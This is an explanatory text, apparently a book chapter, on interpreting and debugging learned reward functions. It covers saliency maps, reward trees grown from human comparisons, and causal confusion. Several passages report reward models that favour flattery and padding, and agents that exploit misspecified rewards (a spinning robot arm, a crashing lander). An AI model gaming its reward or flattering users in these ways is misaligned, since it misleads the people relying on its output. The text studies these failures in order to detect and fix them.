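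### Saliency maps and invented scenes

Michaud and colleagues tried several tools on reward networks that take images as input. A saliency map shows how strongly the reward responds to a slight change in each pixel. An occlusion map shows how the reward changes when the researcher blurs one region at a time. Both suggest which parts of the image the reward might depend on, and the researcher can then test a specific guess with an invented scene, called a counterfactual input.

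In their simplest experiment, an agent on a small grid earned one point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. They trained the reward network directly on the true rewards, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. The network received a picture from before each move and another from after it. The saliency map showed that it relied mostly on the later picture, where the agent covers the goal once it arrives. The researchers guessed that the network gave a point whenever no goal was visible. When they deleted the goal to test this, the network gave a reward close to 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal.

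The consequences of this fault depended on the environment. In a version with goals in both corners, the network's scores were badly wrong, but reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, so an agent trained on those scores did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. But if the grid had contained an object that made all the goals disappear, the agent would have had a reason to head for it. The saliency map could not show whether the fault would be harmless or disastrous.

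The same tools showed that a reward network for the Atari game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to be useful, the network relied on the ball. Rudin points out that a saliency map shows which parts of an image matter but not how the network uses them. In her example, the maps of one dog photograph look nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could create a false sense of security because they may fail to reveal problems.

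### Rewriting the reward in a simpler form

Potential shaping, like the points for joining and leaving a motorway, can complicate a reward without changing the best policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used the same operation to remove it:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The function $\Phi$ gives each state a number, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. A program searches for the $\Phi$ that makes the new reward $r'$ as simple as possible. "Simple" can mean that most rewards are close to zero, or that the reward changes little from one step to the next. The researcher then plots $r'$.

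This avoids Rudin's objection, because the simpler reward is equivalent to the original, not an approximation of it. Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid, where they used shaping to disguise a simple reward. The method recovered something close to the simple reward, even when the shaping was random.

Rewards learned from oracle comparisons were harder to simplify. On the grid they remained noisy, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. In mountain car, a task with a car on a hill, the simplified rewards were clearer but still noisy. The method had produced clean results from shaped versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in what the model had learned. An unreadable result can therefore be a useful warning of such errors, though it doesn't show what they are. Jenner and Gleave also note that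 shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so an agent may in practice behave differently under two rewards that have the same best policy.

### Rewriting responses to explain their scores

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used a language model to edit pairs of chatbot responses, because changing words at random usually produces nonsense. Each edit made the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better in one of 15 respects, such as clarity, harmlessness or length. They then checked whether the reward model's preference changed.

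In one example, a user asked for advice about school exams. Making the preferred response vague lowered its score, but it still scored higher than the alternative. The preference reversed when the response was changed to encourage cheating. Repeating this over many pairs shows how sensitive a reward model is to each attribute. The method needs only the reward model's scores, but it can't detect preferences about attributes that aren't on the list.

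He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, removed the list. They trained a language model to propose its own explanations, then tested whether adding the behaviour named in each explanation to the lower-scoring response raised its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring response lowered that score. They used the explanations that passed both tests as examples for further training. On one reward model, 48% of the best version's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for the method of Jiang and colleagues.

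He and colleagues also found six possible biases in a reward model by examining just 50 pairs of responses, including a preference for padding, overly polished language and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. They added these traits to rejected responses and retrained the model to keep rejecting them. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on the explanations.

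In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five strong reward models and found that well-known biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persisted. They could reduce the simpler biases by adjusting a model's internal state after training, but this did not work for others.

### Looking inside a language reward model

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to describe differences between responses, can also break down a reward model's internal state into features that people can name. Researchers who applied them to a reward model with about seven billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, found that it penalised web addresses and rewarded thanking the user. It also rewarded telling users they were right, even when they were wrong. Switching off these features often only partly removed these effects, so the explanations were incomplete.

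These models calculate their scores as a weighted sum of numbers at the end of the network, and each layer adds something to those numbers. Nadaf (2026) used this in *reward-lens* to divide the score exactly into contributions from different components. In the two eight-billion-parameter reward models that Nadaf tested, the last layers usually contributed most.

Nadaf then replaced each component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one, and measured how much the score changed. The components with the largest contributions were generally not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. These figures are rough because the experiment used only three pairs of responses per model, but they suggest that even an exact breakdown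 of a score can mislead someone who treats it as a list of causes.

Tests with known answers are rare in this area. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden decision trees. They checked whether interpretability tools helped another language model work out the rules from ten examples. When the trained models gave no explanation or a false one, tools related to saliency maps improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The trained models were not reward models, but their rules were much simpler than the preferences a reward model has to learn.

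### What would settle the choice

A reader can see exactly how a small decision tree computes reward, provided its features measure what their names suggest. An explanation of a neural network warrants the same confidence only if it predicts the network's scores on new inputs, particularly the unusual ones that an agent might discover during training. Results from He and colleagues show that current explanations of language reward models still fall well short of this standard.

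To measure the performance lost, researchers should fit both kinds of model to the same comparisons and then compare the true quality of the trained agents. They should also make the comparison fair to the readable model. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network, and she expects people to improve their data after reading the first results.

Readability is useful only if readers catch real errors. Kalra and Brown already knew about the gap in their CartPole data when they examined the tree. In a harder test, researchers would hide faults in several reward models and give some people the trees, others a neural network with explanations, and others only videos of the agents. They should also count false alarms, since a reward that looks wrong can still produce good behaviour.

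Someone with a few dozen meaningful measurements can fit both a tree and a network before choosing between them. Rudin accepts unreadable models as a way to find out what accuracy is possible. If the network predicts people's choices much better, the tree may lack an important feature. The comparisons that only the network gets right are a good place to look for it.

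## Growing a reward tree, step by step

To build a reward tree, a program has to choose the tests, decide how many to keep and give each leaf a reward. All it has to work from is a set of recordings and people's comparisons between them. Bewley and Lecue published a method for this in 2022, and Bewley and colleagues refined it later that year. Both versions have four stages:

1. Give each whole trajectory a score that fits the comparisons.
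2. Give each leaf an average of those scores, weighted by the time each trajectory spent in the leaf.
3. Grow the tree by repeatedly adding the test that most improves the fit.
4. Prune the tree, with a penalty for every leaf it keeps.

Scoring leaves and adding tests happen together, because every candidate test creates two leaves that need rewards.

### Why the program can't fit the whole tree at once

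Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each number in the model slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. This works only if small changes to the model cause small changes in the loss. Suppose a tree tests whether the distance to a goal is below 4, and the recordings contain distances of 3 and 5 but nothing in between. Moving the threshold to 4.1 leaves every recorded step in the same leaf, so the loss stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction is better. Moving it past 5 sends several steps to a different leaf at once, and the loss jumps. The tree also can't switch gradually from testing distance to testing speed.

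*GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) gets around these obstacles by making predictions with the yes-or-no test but calculating gradients from a smoothed version. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) extends this approach to groups of trees. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) rejected the gradient methods they knew of because these produced tests that combined several features, such as "twice the distance plus the speed is below 10". Such tests are hard to read when there are dozens of features.

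Trying every possible tree is impractical too. Bewley and colleagues tested their method on simulated aircraft, with 200 trajectories of about 20 steps and 30 features. That allows up to 120,000 first tests and about 14 billion ways to choose two tests in a row. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues point out in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) that finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard. This means no known method does it quickly in every case.

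Bewley and Lecue therefore split the problem into stages, each with its own simpler target. After trying several alternatives, they found that this approach ran quickly and that its rewards were much less sensitive to small changes in the data.

### Scoring whole trajectories

In the first stage, the program gives every trajectory one score and adjusts the scores to fit people's answers as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. This stage doesn't use what happened inside each trajectory.

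Bewley and Lecue originally used Thurstone's model, with a calculation that converts each answer directly into a gap between two scores. A completely certain answer would imply an infinite gap, so they treated even the firmest preference as 90% certain. The later version switched to Bradley-Terry partly to avoid this distortion. Bewley and Lecue had tried Bradley-Terry with different fitting algorithms but rejected it because most scores came out close to zero while a few were several orders of magnitude larger, and a single mistaken answer could reorder the whole ranking.

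Bradley-Terry scores can also grow without limit if the answers never contradict one another, because moving the scores further apart always makes those answers more probable. The program stops when further changes barely improve the fit, then rescales the scores so that their standard deviation equals the average number of steps in a trajectory.

Finally, the program shifts the scores so that either the lowest or the highest is zero, which gives every reward in the tree the same sign. The designer chooses the sign, and the choice matters when episodes can vary in length. Bewley and colleagues used negative rewards in a landing task to encourage an early finish, which usually meant success, and positive rewards in tasks of fixed length. They also had the impression that rewards were easier to compare when all had the same sign.

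### From scores to leaf rewards

The program now has to divide each trajectory's score among its steps. It gives every step an equal share, and the reward for a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall into it:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,\dfrac{g_i}{T_i}}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the score of trajectory $i$, $T_i$ is its number of steps, and $n_{i\ell}$ is the number of those steps that fall into leaf $\ell$.

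For example, take three recordings of an agent heading for a goal. A person prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, and the first stage has produced scores of 4, 2 and 0. (The example leaves out the rescaling, which would multiply all the rewards by the same factor.)

| Trajectory | Score | Share per step | Distance to the goal at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 6, 3, 1, 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 6, 5, 3, 3 |
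| C | 0 | 0 | 6, 6, 5, 6 |

The tree starts as a single leaf containing all 12 steps. Their shares add up to 6, so every step gets a reward of 0.5 and every trajectory has a return of 2. The method counts a preference as correctly predicted only if the model gives the person's choice a probability above 50%. Ties therefore count as errors, so the tree gets all three preferences wrong.

Now add a test for whether the distance is below 4. Three steps of A and two of B pass, with shares that add up to 4, so the near leaf has a reward of 4/5 = 0.8. The other seven steps have shares that add up to 2, so the far leaf has a reward of 2/7, or about 0.286. The returns become:

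- A: 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.286 ≈ 2.69
- B: 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.286 ≈ 2.17
- C: 4 × 0.286 ≈ 1.14

The tree now predicts all three preferences correctly, but the gaps between its returns are much smaller than the gaps between the original scores. The scores imply an 88% chance that a person prefers A to B, while the returns imply only 63%. The gaps shrink because a leaf's reward is an average of the trajectories' shares per step, so it can't be higher than the largest share or lower than the smallest.

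### Why the credit is spread evenly

Bewley and Lecue could not know in advance which steps had earned a trajectory its score, and they considered equal shares the weakest assumption they could make. They also tried a standard regression, which finds the leaf rewards whose totals come closest to the scores. In the example, regression gives rewards of 1.25 and −0.04 and returns of 3.71, 2.43 and −0.14, which are much closer to the scores of 4, 2 and 0.

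With real data, though, regression gave unstable results. A leaf visited only by an especially good or bad trajectory, even for one step, could receive an extremely high or low reward, while many other leaves received almost nothing. Regression also makes each leaf's reward depend on the others, so the program has to recalculate every reward for each test it considers. With equal shares, a new test changes only the rewards of the two leaves it creates.

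Another candidate was TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video game players from the results of team matches. Bewley and Lecue treated each leaf as a player and each trajectory as a team, weighting each leaf by the time the trajectory spent in it. This gave plausible and robust rewards for a fixed tree, but each change to the tree required rerunning the whole calculation, which took on the order of seconds. At one second per test, checking 120,000 candidate changes would take 33 hours.

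Equal shares also make a leaf's reward easy to trace. Anyone who questions the 0.8 in the example can see that it comes from three steps of A and two of B, then look up the comparisons used to score A and B.

### Where even credit goes wrong

In the example, A's first step gets a share of 1 and C's first step gets 0, although both are six units from the goal. Averaging reduces this kind of error when good and bad trajectories pass through the same states. But a state that appears only in good trajectories gets a high reward whether or not it contributed to their success.

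Bewley and colleagues found an extreme case in a task where one aircraft chases another. One leaf of the tree contained a single step, taken from the eighth-best of 200 trajectories, so the leaf took on that trajectory's high average, although the aircraft were far apart at that moment. Averaging over even a few steps from worse trajectories would have lowered the reward.

Spreading credit evenly can also produce the wrong rewards even with plenty of data. In one of Bewley and Lecue's tasks, a simulated car had to reach a goal in an area with four obstacles. The tree trained on the survey participants' comparisons rewarded the car for facing away from the goal in some positions far from it. Bewley and Lecue traced this to the recordings, in which successful cars often turned away at first to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck. Each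 step counts separately, so a car that is stuck for 100 steps has 100 times as much influence on a leaf as one that passes through in a single step. A test for contact with an obstacle would have addressed the problem directly, and the data included that measurement. Bewley and Lecue weren't sure why the program didn't use it, but suggested that people may not have penalised collisions consistently.

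People may not weigh every moment equally. Bewley and Lecue cite the peak-end rule from psychology, under which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moments and its end. To reduce this effect, they showed videos side by side on a loop, with no time limit. They still considered the assumption that people judge by a plain sum mathematically convenient but not psychologically well supported, and called for a better one.

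### Choosing the tests

For every leaf, the program tries each feature with each possible threshold and keeps the test that most improves the fit. The later version places thresholds halfway between neighbouring recorded values, which in the example gives 2, 4 and 5.5. Bewley and Lecue measured the fit by the variation in the shares within each leaf:

$$\text{variation} = \sum_\ell \sum_i n_{i\ell}\left(\frac{g_i}{T_i} - r_\ell\right)^2$$

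The total is low when each leaf contains steps from trajectories of similar quality. CART, a standard decision-tree algorithm from 1984, uses the same criterion, so Bewley and Lecue could run existing fast software almost unchanged.

This criterion is only loosely connected to the purpose of the tree, which is to predict preferences. Bewley and colleagues therefore tried the 0-1 loss, the number of mispredicted preferences:

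$$\text{errors} = \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \left[\,P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \le 0.5\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They also tried the negative log-likelihood, but it was far slower and more likely to overfit.

In the example, both criteria choose the same test:

| Test | Reward if yes | Reward if no | Returns of A, B and C | Variation | Errors |
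|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00 | 3 |
| Distance below 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.80, 1.60, 1.60 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Distance below 4 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 2.69, 2.17, 1.14 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Distance below 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.23, 2.23, 1.54 | 1.66 | 1 |

Under the error criterion, the tree now stops growing because there are no errors left to remove. But splitting the near leaf at a distance of 2 would still reduce the variation from 1.23 to 1.10, without changing the order of the three trajectories. Under the variation criterion, the tree keeps growing to its maximum size, which was 100 leaves in both studies, and pruning then has to remove whatever isn't useful.

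Counting errors worked better in the aircraft experiments. This is surprising, because van der Linden and colleagues found the opposite for classification trees, which sort items into categories. Across 109 datasets, trees grown one test at a time were significantly less accurate when the program chose each test by counting errors. A useful test in a classification tree often leaves the same category in the majority on both sides, so the error count doesn't change. In a reward tree, a new test can alter the return of every trajectory that passes through the leaf, so it is more likely to change the error count. The variation criterion may also favour any feature that happens to identify which trajectory a step came from, because steps at the same distance can have shares of 1, 0.5 and 0.

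### What a greedy search can miss

This way of growing a tree is greedy, because the program picks the best test at each step without looking ahead. Suppose passengers like a car to go fast on a clear road and slowly near cyclists, and dislike the reverse. If the recordings contain equal amounts of all four combinations of speed and distance to a cyclist, neither speed nor distance alone makes a difference on average. The pattern appears only when the two tests are used together, so a greedy program may miss it and pick an unrelated test that helps slightly by chance, or stop.

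Studies of classification trees suggest how much accuracy greedy growth can lose. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite an average accuracy gap of 1 to 2 percentage points between greedy trees and optimal ones, and up to 10 points on some datasets. They found that greedy choices reduce accuracy most near the top of the tree and very little near the leaves. Their method searches thoroughly at the top and greedily lower down, and runs over 100 times faster than the leading methods that search thoroughly throughout.

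In experiments by van der Linden and colleagues, greedy trees could match the accuracy of the best possible trees if their depth was not limited, but they stayed larger even with more data. A greedy search may therefore give a reward tree extra leaves, which make it harder to read.

Bewley and colleagues said future work should move beyond greedy search. The fastest exact methods save time by solving each branch of the tree separately. That would suit the variation criterion, since the variation in a leaf depends only on the steps inside it. But the number of mispredicted preferences depends on returns, which add up rewards from leaves across the tree, so the branches can't be solved separately.

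### Pruning

After growing the tree, the program removes tests one at a time, merging two leaves into one, until only a single leaf remains. Bewley and Lecue removed tests in the reverse of the order in which the program had added them. In the later version, the program removes whichever test leaves the fewest errors. It then looks back over all the trees in this sequence and picks the one with the lowest total of:

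$$\text{errors} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}$$

Bewley and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005. They report errors as a share of all comparisons, and on that scale an extra leaf must correct at least five preferences in every 1,000 to be worth including. Bewley and Lecue used a penalty of 0.01 with a loss based on Thurstone's model.

Pruning can shrink a tree even without a penalty. A test that reduced errors when the program added it may become useless or harmful once other tests are in place.

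The penalty keeps trees readable and may also reduce causal confusion. Some evidence supports counting leaves instead of limiting depth. Babbar and colleagues describe research in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret, and preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to the penalty. They used one value for all four tasks to avoid accusations of picking the best result for each. Someone building a tree for practical use doesn't need this restriction and can compare the trees that several penalties produce.

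### Tests on one feature at a time

Each test compares one feature with one threshold, which keeps it readable but limits the boundaries the tree can represent. The designer can compensate by supplying better features. A tree that has only the positions and velocities of two aircraft would need many tests to determine whether they are getting closer, but one test is enough if closing speed is a feature.

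Bewley and Lecue applied tests directly to the numbers that described the state and the action. In the aircraft simulator, each step had 78 of these numbers, covering the action and the states before and after it. Bewley and colleagues consulted engineers and replaced the numbers with 30 features, such as altitude, distance and closing speed. They wanted the features to cover what mattered in all three flying tasks without revealing too much about any one of them.

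The experiments could not show what happens when an important feature is missing, because the comparisons came from oracles whose true rewards used only features from the same list of 30.

### Extending the old tree or starting again

New comparisons keep arriving while the agent trains, so the program has to update the tree many times. Bewley and Lecue started each update from the existing tree, adding tests and then pruning. Bewley and colleagues found that this could lock in poor early choices. The program chooses the test at the top of the tree using the earliest comparisons, when there are few recordings and most show an untrained agent. Later updates can easily change the tests near the leaves, but they remove the top test only if pruning also removes every test below it.

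The later version discards the old tree and grows a new one from a single leaf at every update. The tests still tend to stabilize during training, because each new batch of comparisons is a smaller fraction of the total.

Regrowing the tree from scratch makes the process harder to monitor. When the program extends an existing tree, each update is a short list of splits and merges, a record that Bewley and Lecue considered a powerful aid to finding faults. A regrown tree can give similar rewards through a different arrangement of tests, so the person checking it has to compare two whole trees to see what has changed.

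## Checking a reward tree and correcting it

A tree can agree with most of people's comparisons and still reward the wrong behaviour. Someone should therefore read it before an agent trains on it, and look again once training is under way. These checks start with the ones that take the least effort:

1. Read the tests at the top of the tree, which affect the most steps.
2. Ask whether each feature should affect the reward, and whether an important one is missing.
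3. Compare the thresholds with known facts about the task.
4. Trace any suspicious leaf to the recordings and comparisons that produced its reward.
5. Train an agent and watch which leaves it visits.

Bewley and Lecue examined their own trees in much this way. Their experiments produced both good and bad rewards, so the results show what the checks can find.

### Results on four tasks

The experiments used four simulated tasks:

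- Pendulum: swing a pole upright and hold it there.
- LunarLander: bring a spacecraft down gently on a landing pad.
- FoodLava: cross a small maze from a random starting point, keeping out of a region of lava and ending in a region of food.
- RoboCar: drive a car past four obstacles to a goal. The car always starts in the same place, facing right, and the goal moves to a random position for each episode.

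Each task had a hand-written reward, which Bewley and Lecue treated as the true measure of success. They trained a pilot agent on it and kept recordings from throughout its training, including clumsy early attempts. In two experiments, an oracle or the survey participants compared these fixed recordings. In the other two, an oracle or one person compared recordings of the new agent as it learned.

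Each of the 62 survey participants compared ten pairs of videos for each task, giving 620 comparisons per task, while the other experiments used 600. Participants rated how strongly they preferred one video to the other on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Source of comparisons | Pendulum | LunarLander | FoodLava | RoboCar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, fixed recordings | Matched the pilot | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the pilot | Matched the pilot |
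| 62 people, fixed recordings | Slightly below the oracle result | Slightly below the oracle result | Failed | Failed |
| Oracle, during training | Slightly better than with fixed recordings | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| One person, during training | Not tried | Failed, then almost matched the pilot | Failed, then almost matched the pilot | Not tried |

The survey participants did not know the hand-written rewards, but their comparisons were enough to teach an agent to balance a pole and land a spacecraft. The participants also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and the method failed on the tasks they found harder.

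The fixed recordings can't fully explain the two failures, because the oracle compared the same recordings and its trees worked on every task. People's answers were probably less consistent than the oracle's. The survey was also at a disadvantage because the program could not update its tree until all the answers were in, so it chose pairs at random instead of concentrating on promising or uncertain recordings. Bewley and Lecue thought regular updates would have improved the results.

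In FoodLava, the survey tree gave a large reward to the entire upper third of the maze. The agent learned to reach this area but had no reason to go on to the food. Most of the recorded agents that reached it had continued to the food, so spreading credit evenly over their steps did not show that the final steps to the food mattered.

### Reading the RoboCar tree

The top two tests in the RoboCar survey tree look right. They give the highest reward when the car is within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller positive reward when it is within 5.84. Someone who checked only these two tests would probably approve the tree.

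The faulty rules are further down the tree and apply when the car is still far from the goal. They penalise the car for moving more than about 1.65 units to either side of the line on which it starts. The goal can be well outside this narrow corridor, so the car's position across the arena should not affect the reward. Inside the corridor, the tree rewards the car for facing away from the goal, the fault that Bewley and Lecue traced to drives around obstacles.

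The thresholds are a clue to the cause. The tree rewards the car for facing more than about 124 degrees away from the goal, with almost the same limit on the left and right. Bewley and Lecue inferred from this symmetry that the tests reflected a consistent pattern in the recordings. Another direction test, at about 39 degrees to one side, had no counterpart on the other, and they attributed it to chance. More recordings of the same kind should remove a chance pattern but would reinforce a consistent one.

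When a task has exact boundaries, a reader can compare the tree's thresholds with them. In FoodLava, for example, the food occupies the corner where both coordinates are at least 8. One tree, grown from oracle labels during training, gave its highest reward where the horizontal coordinate was at least 7.95 and the vertical coordinate was at least 8.06.

The corridor comes from the recorded drives. The car starts facing right, so it can most easily reach goals on that side, and most of the successful drives went straight ahead. Steps inside the corridor therefore often came from high-scoring drives. To examine a leaf, Bewley and Lecue plotted the score per step of every labelled recording that passed through it and the time each recording spent there. A wide spread of scores means that the leaf mixes steps from good and bad recordings, so its average is a poor guide to any one of them.

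They also counted how many steps one agent spent in each leaf during 1,000 training episodes. By episode 50, the agent had learned to avoid the penalties for leaving the corridor. After that, it explored less and mostly collected moderate rewards inside the corridor. Its visits to the leaf closest to the goal peaked around episode 700 and then declined.

The agent's total reward would not have revealed the problem. Episodes 950 and 975 both ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, but the car reached the goal in only one of them. In the other, it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

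Bewley and Lecue's explanation fits the recordings and the agent's behaviour, but they did not remove the corridor rule from the tree and retrain the car to test whether that would fix the driving.

### When two explanations fit the same comparisons

The corridor rule is an example of causal confusion, since staying in the corridor merely accompanied success. (*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion.)

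This can happen even when a tree fits every comparison. In the earlier example with three drives, the distance to the goal was below 4 on three steps of A, two steps of B and no steps of C. Suppose the car was inside a corridor on exactly those five steps and outside it on the other seven. A corridor test would then split the steps the same way as the distance test. Both tests would produce leaf rewards of 0.8 and 0.29 and predict all three preferences correctly. More comparisons of these three drives would not help the program choose between the tests.

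A fourth drive, D, has the same distances as A but is entirely outside the corridor. A person prefers D to B. The table gives each drive's return under the existing leaf rewards.

| Drive | Distance at each step | Steps below 4 | Steps in corridor | Return with distance test | Return with corridor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| B | 6, 5, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
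| C | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| D | 6, 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.69 | 1.14 |

The corridor test now gets a preference wrong, and changing the leaf rewards can't fix it. A spent more steps in the corridor than B, and D spent fewer, so A beats B only if a step inside is worth more than a step outside, while D beats B only if it is worth less. The distance test has no such conflict, because it always gives D the same return as A.

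Someone who has read the tree knows to look for a recording of a drive that reaches the goal without using the corridor. The agent may not produce one, since its reward discourages it from leaving the corridor. Bewley and Lecue suggest taking fixed recordings from agents trained to behave in many different ways. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues obtained varied recordings from agents partly trained on different reward functions. Another idea is to tell people what is in doubt, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where a robot arm names the feature it is unsure about before asking a person for new demonstrations.

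### High accuracy with bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using neural reward models and oracle labels. They trained each model on up to 52,326 comparisons and tested it on new recordings of the same kind. They called a reward misidentified if it passed this test but led to a bad policy.

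| Task for a simulated robot | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the successful one. The agent had done what the reward encouraged, so a failure of reinforcement learning would not explain these results.

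In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement was associated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and spinning let the agent reach speeds far beyond any in the reward model's training data. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. The reward model learned that moving the spoon in that direction was good, and the robot kept moving it that way until it was behind the patient's head.

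Asking whether each feature belongs would help with the spinning arm, because the arm's speed should not have earned reward. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features from the reaching task, performance improved greatly. The same change did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter there. The model was wrong only about what should happen once the spoon had passed the mouth. A reader has to consider each feature's whole range, including values that never appeared in the recordings.

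The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe every relevant feature, but only 4% of the time when the model could not observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. A reward model can therefore need a feature to judge behaviour even if the agent doesn't need it to behave well.

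More data did not reliably solve the problem. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. A larger network and error-free labels did not produce successful scratching either. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. They did not test trees, but the result supports giving a reward model features that already capture what people care about.

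Reward models' accuracy on new comparisons poorly predicted the quality of the policy. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. Simulated labelling mistakes could also ruin a policy while accuracy stayed high. The test recordings resembled the training recordings, so they contained the same misleading patterns. A reward tree with high accuracy may likewise produce a poor policy.

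### Loose rewards

The trees that one person helped to grow during training had a different fault. Bewley and Lecue call these trees' rewards "loose", meaning that the trees rewarded the right behaviour but also some of the wrong behaviour close to it.

The person, one of the authors, worked on FoodLava and LunarLander. In the first run of each task, labelling stopped after 100 episodes and the agent continued to train on the fixed tree. In FoodLava, the highest reward covered an area larger than the food, and the agent sometimes stopped just short of the food. In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, so the spacecraft came down fast and crashed. Both agents scored well on the learned reward while their true performance gradually declined.

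For the second run, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. Labelling continued for 300 of the 400 episodes in FoodLava and 190 of the 200 in LunarLander. This gave the person time to see what the agent did with the reward and correct it.

The new FoodLava tree kept its highest reward within the food region, and the agent reliably entered it. The new LunarLander tree rewarded a slow descent and penalised any descent faster than 0.55 in the simulator's units. The spacecraft now slowed as it approached the ground. Both agents performed almost as well as the pilot, and neither got worse later.

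The repair makes sense, but there is little evidence that it works. Bewley and Lecue ran each version once per task. The same person labelled both runs and had seen how the first one failed before labelling the second, so some of the improvement may have come from better labelling. In LunarLander, only ten episodes remained after labelling ended, which left little time for a decline to appear.

Someone who reads a tree early can also miss a loose reward. A rule that rewards being near the ground may look reasonable until an agent starts crashing, although a reader who looks for missing features might notice that speed is absent. The person checking the tree should reread it after each large change in the agent's behaviour.

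### Can people use what they read?

Bewley and Lecue diagnosed trees they had grown themselves, on tasks whose true rewards they knew. There seems to be no published user study of reward trees, so it is unclear how well other people would find the same faults. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested explanations with 286 participants, including decision trees but not reward trees. Studies of other readable rewards give mixed results.

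In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning were shown pairs of reward functions and picked the one in each pair that best matched a ranking of 12 trajectories. They believed an expert had made the ranking, and they could also watch videos of the trajectories. The environment was a smaller version of the grid with the hungry and thirsty creature, and the rewards depended on little more than hunger and thirst.

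Given only the reward functions and the ranked videos, the 11 participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six did no better than chance, but at least three were always right. One participant found it hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

Participants did much better when they also saw a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. It measures how well a reward function's ranking of the trajectories agrees with the expert's:

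$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The full formula also adjusts for ties. A reward function that agrees with the expert on five of six pairs scores 0.67. When participants saw this type of score, they chose correctly 93% of the time. Adding a chart of where the rankings differed raised this to 95%. People therefore made much better use of a readable reward when they could also see how it ranked real behaviour.

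The coefficient has the same weakness as accuracy on new comparisons. The reward that made the robot arm spin agreed with the oracle on 96.6% of new pairs, so its coefficient would have been about 0.93.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights in a LunarLander reward function to match an expert's preferences. All of them could see the return that their reward gave to each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The practitioners who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

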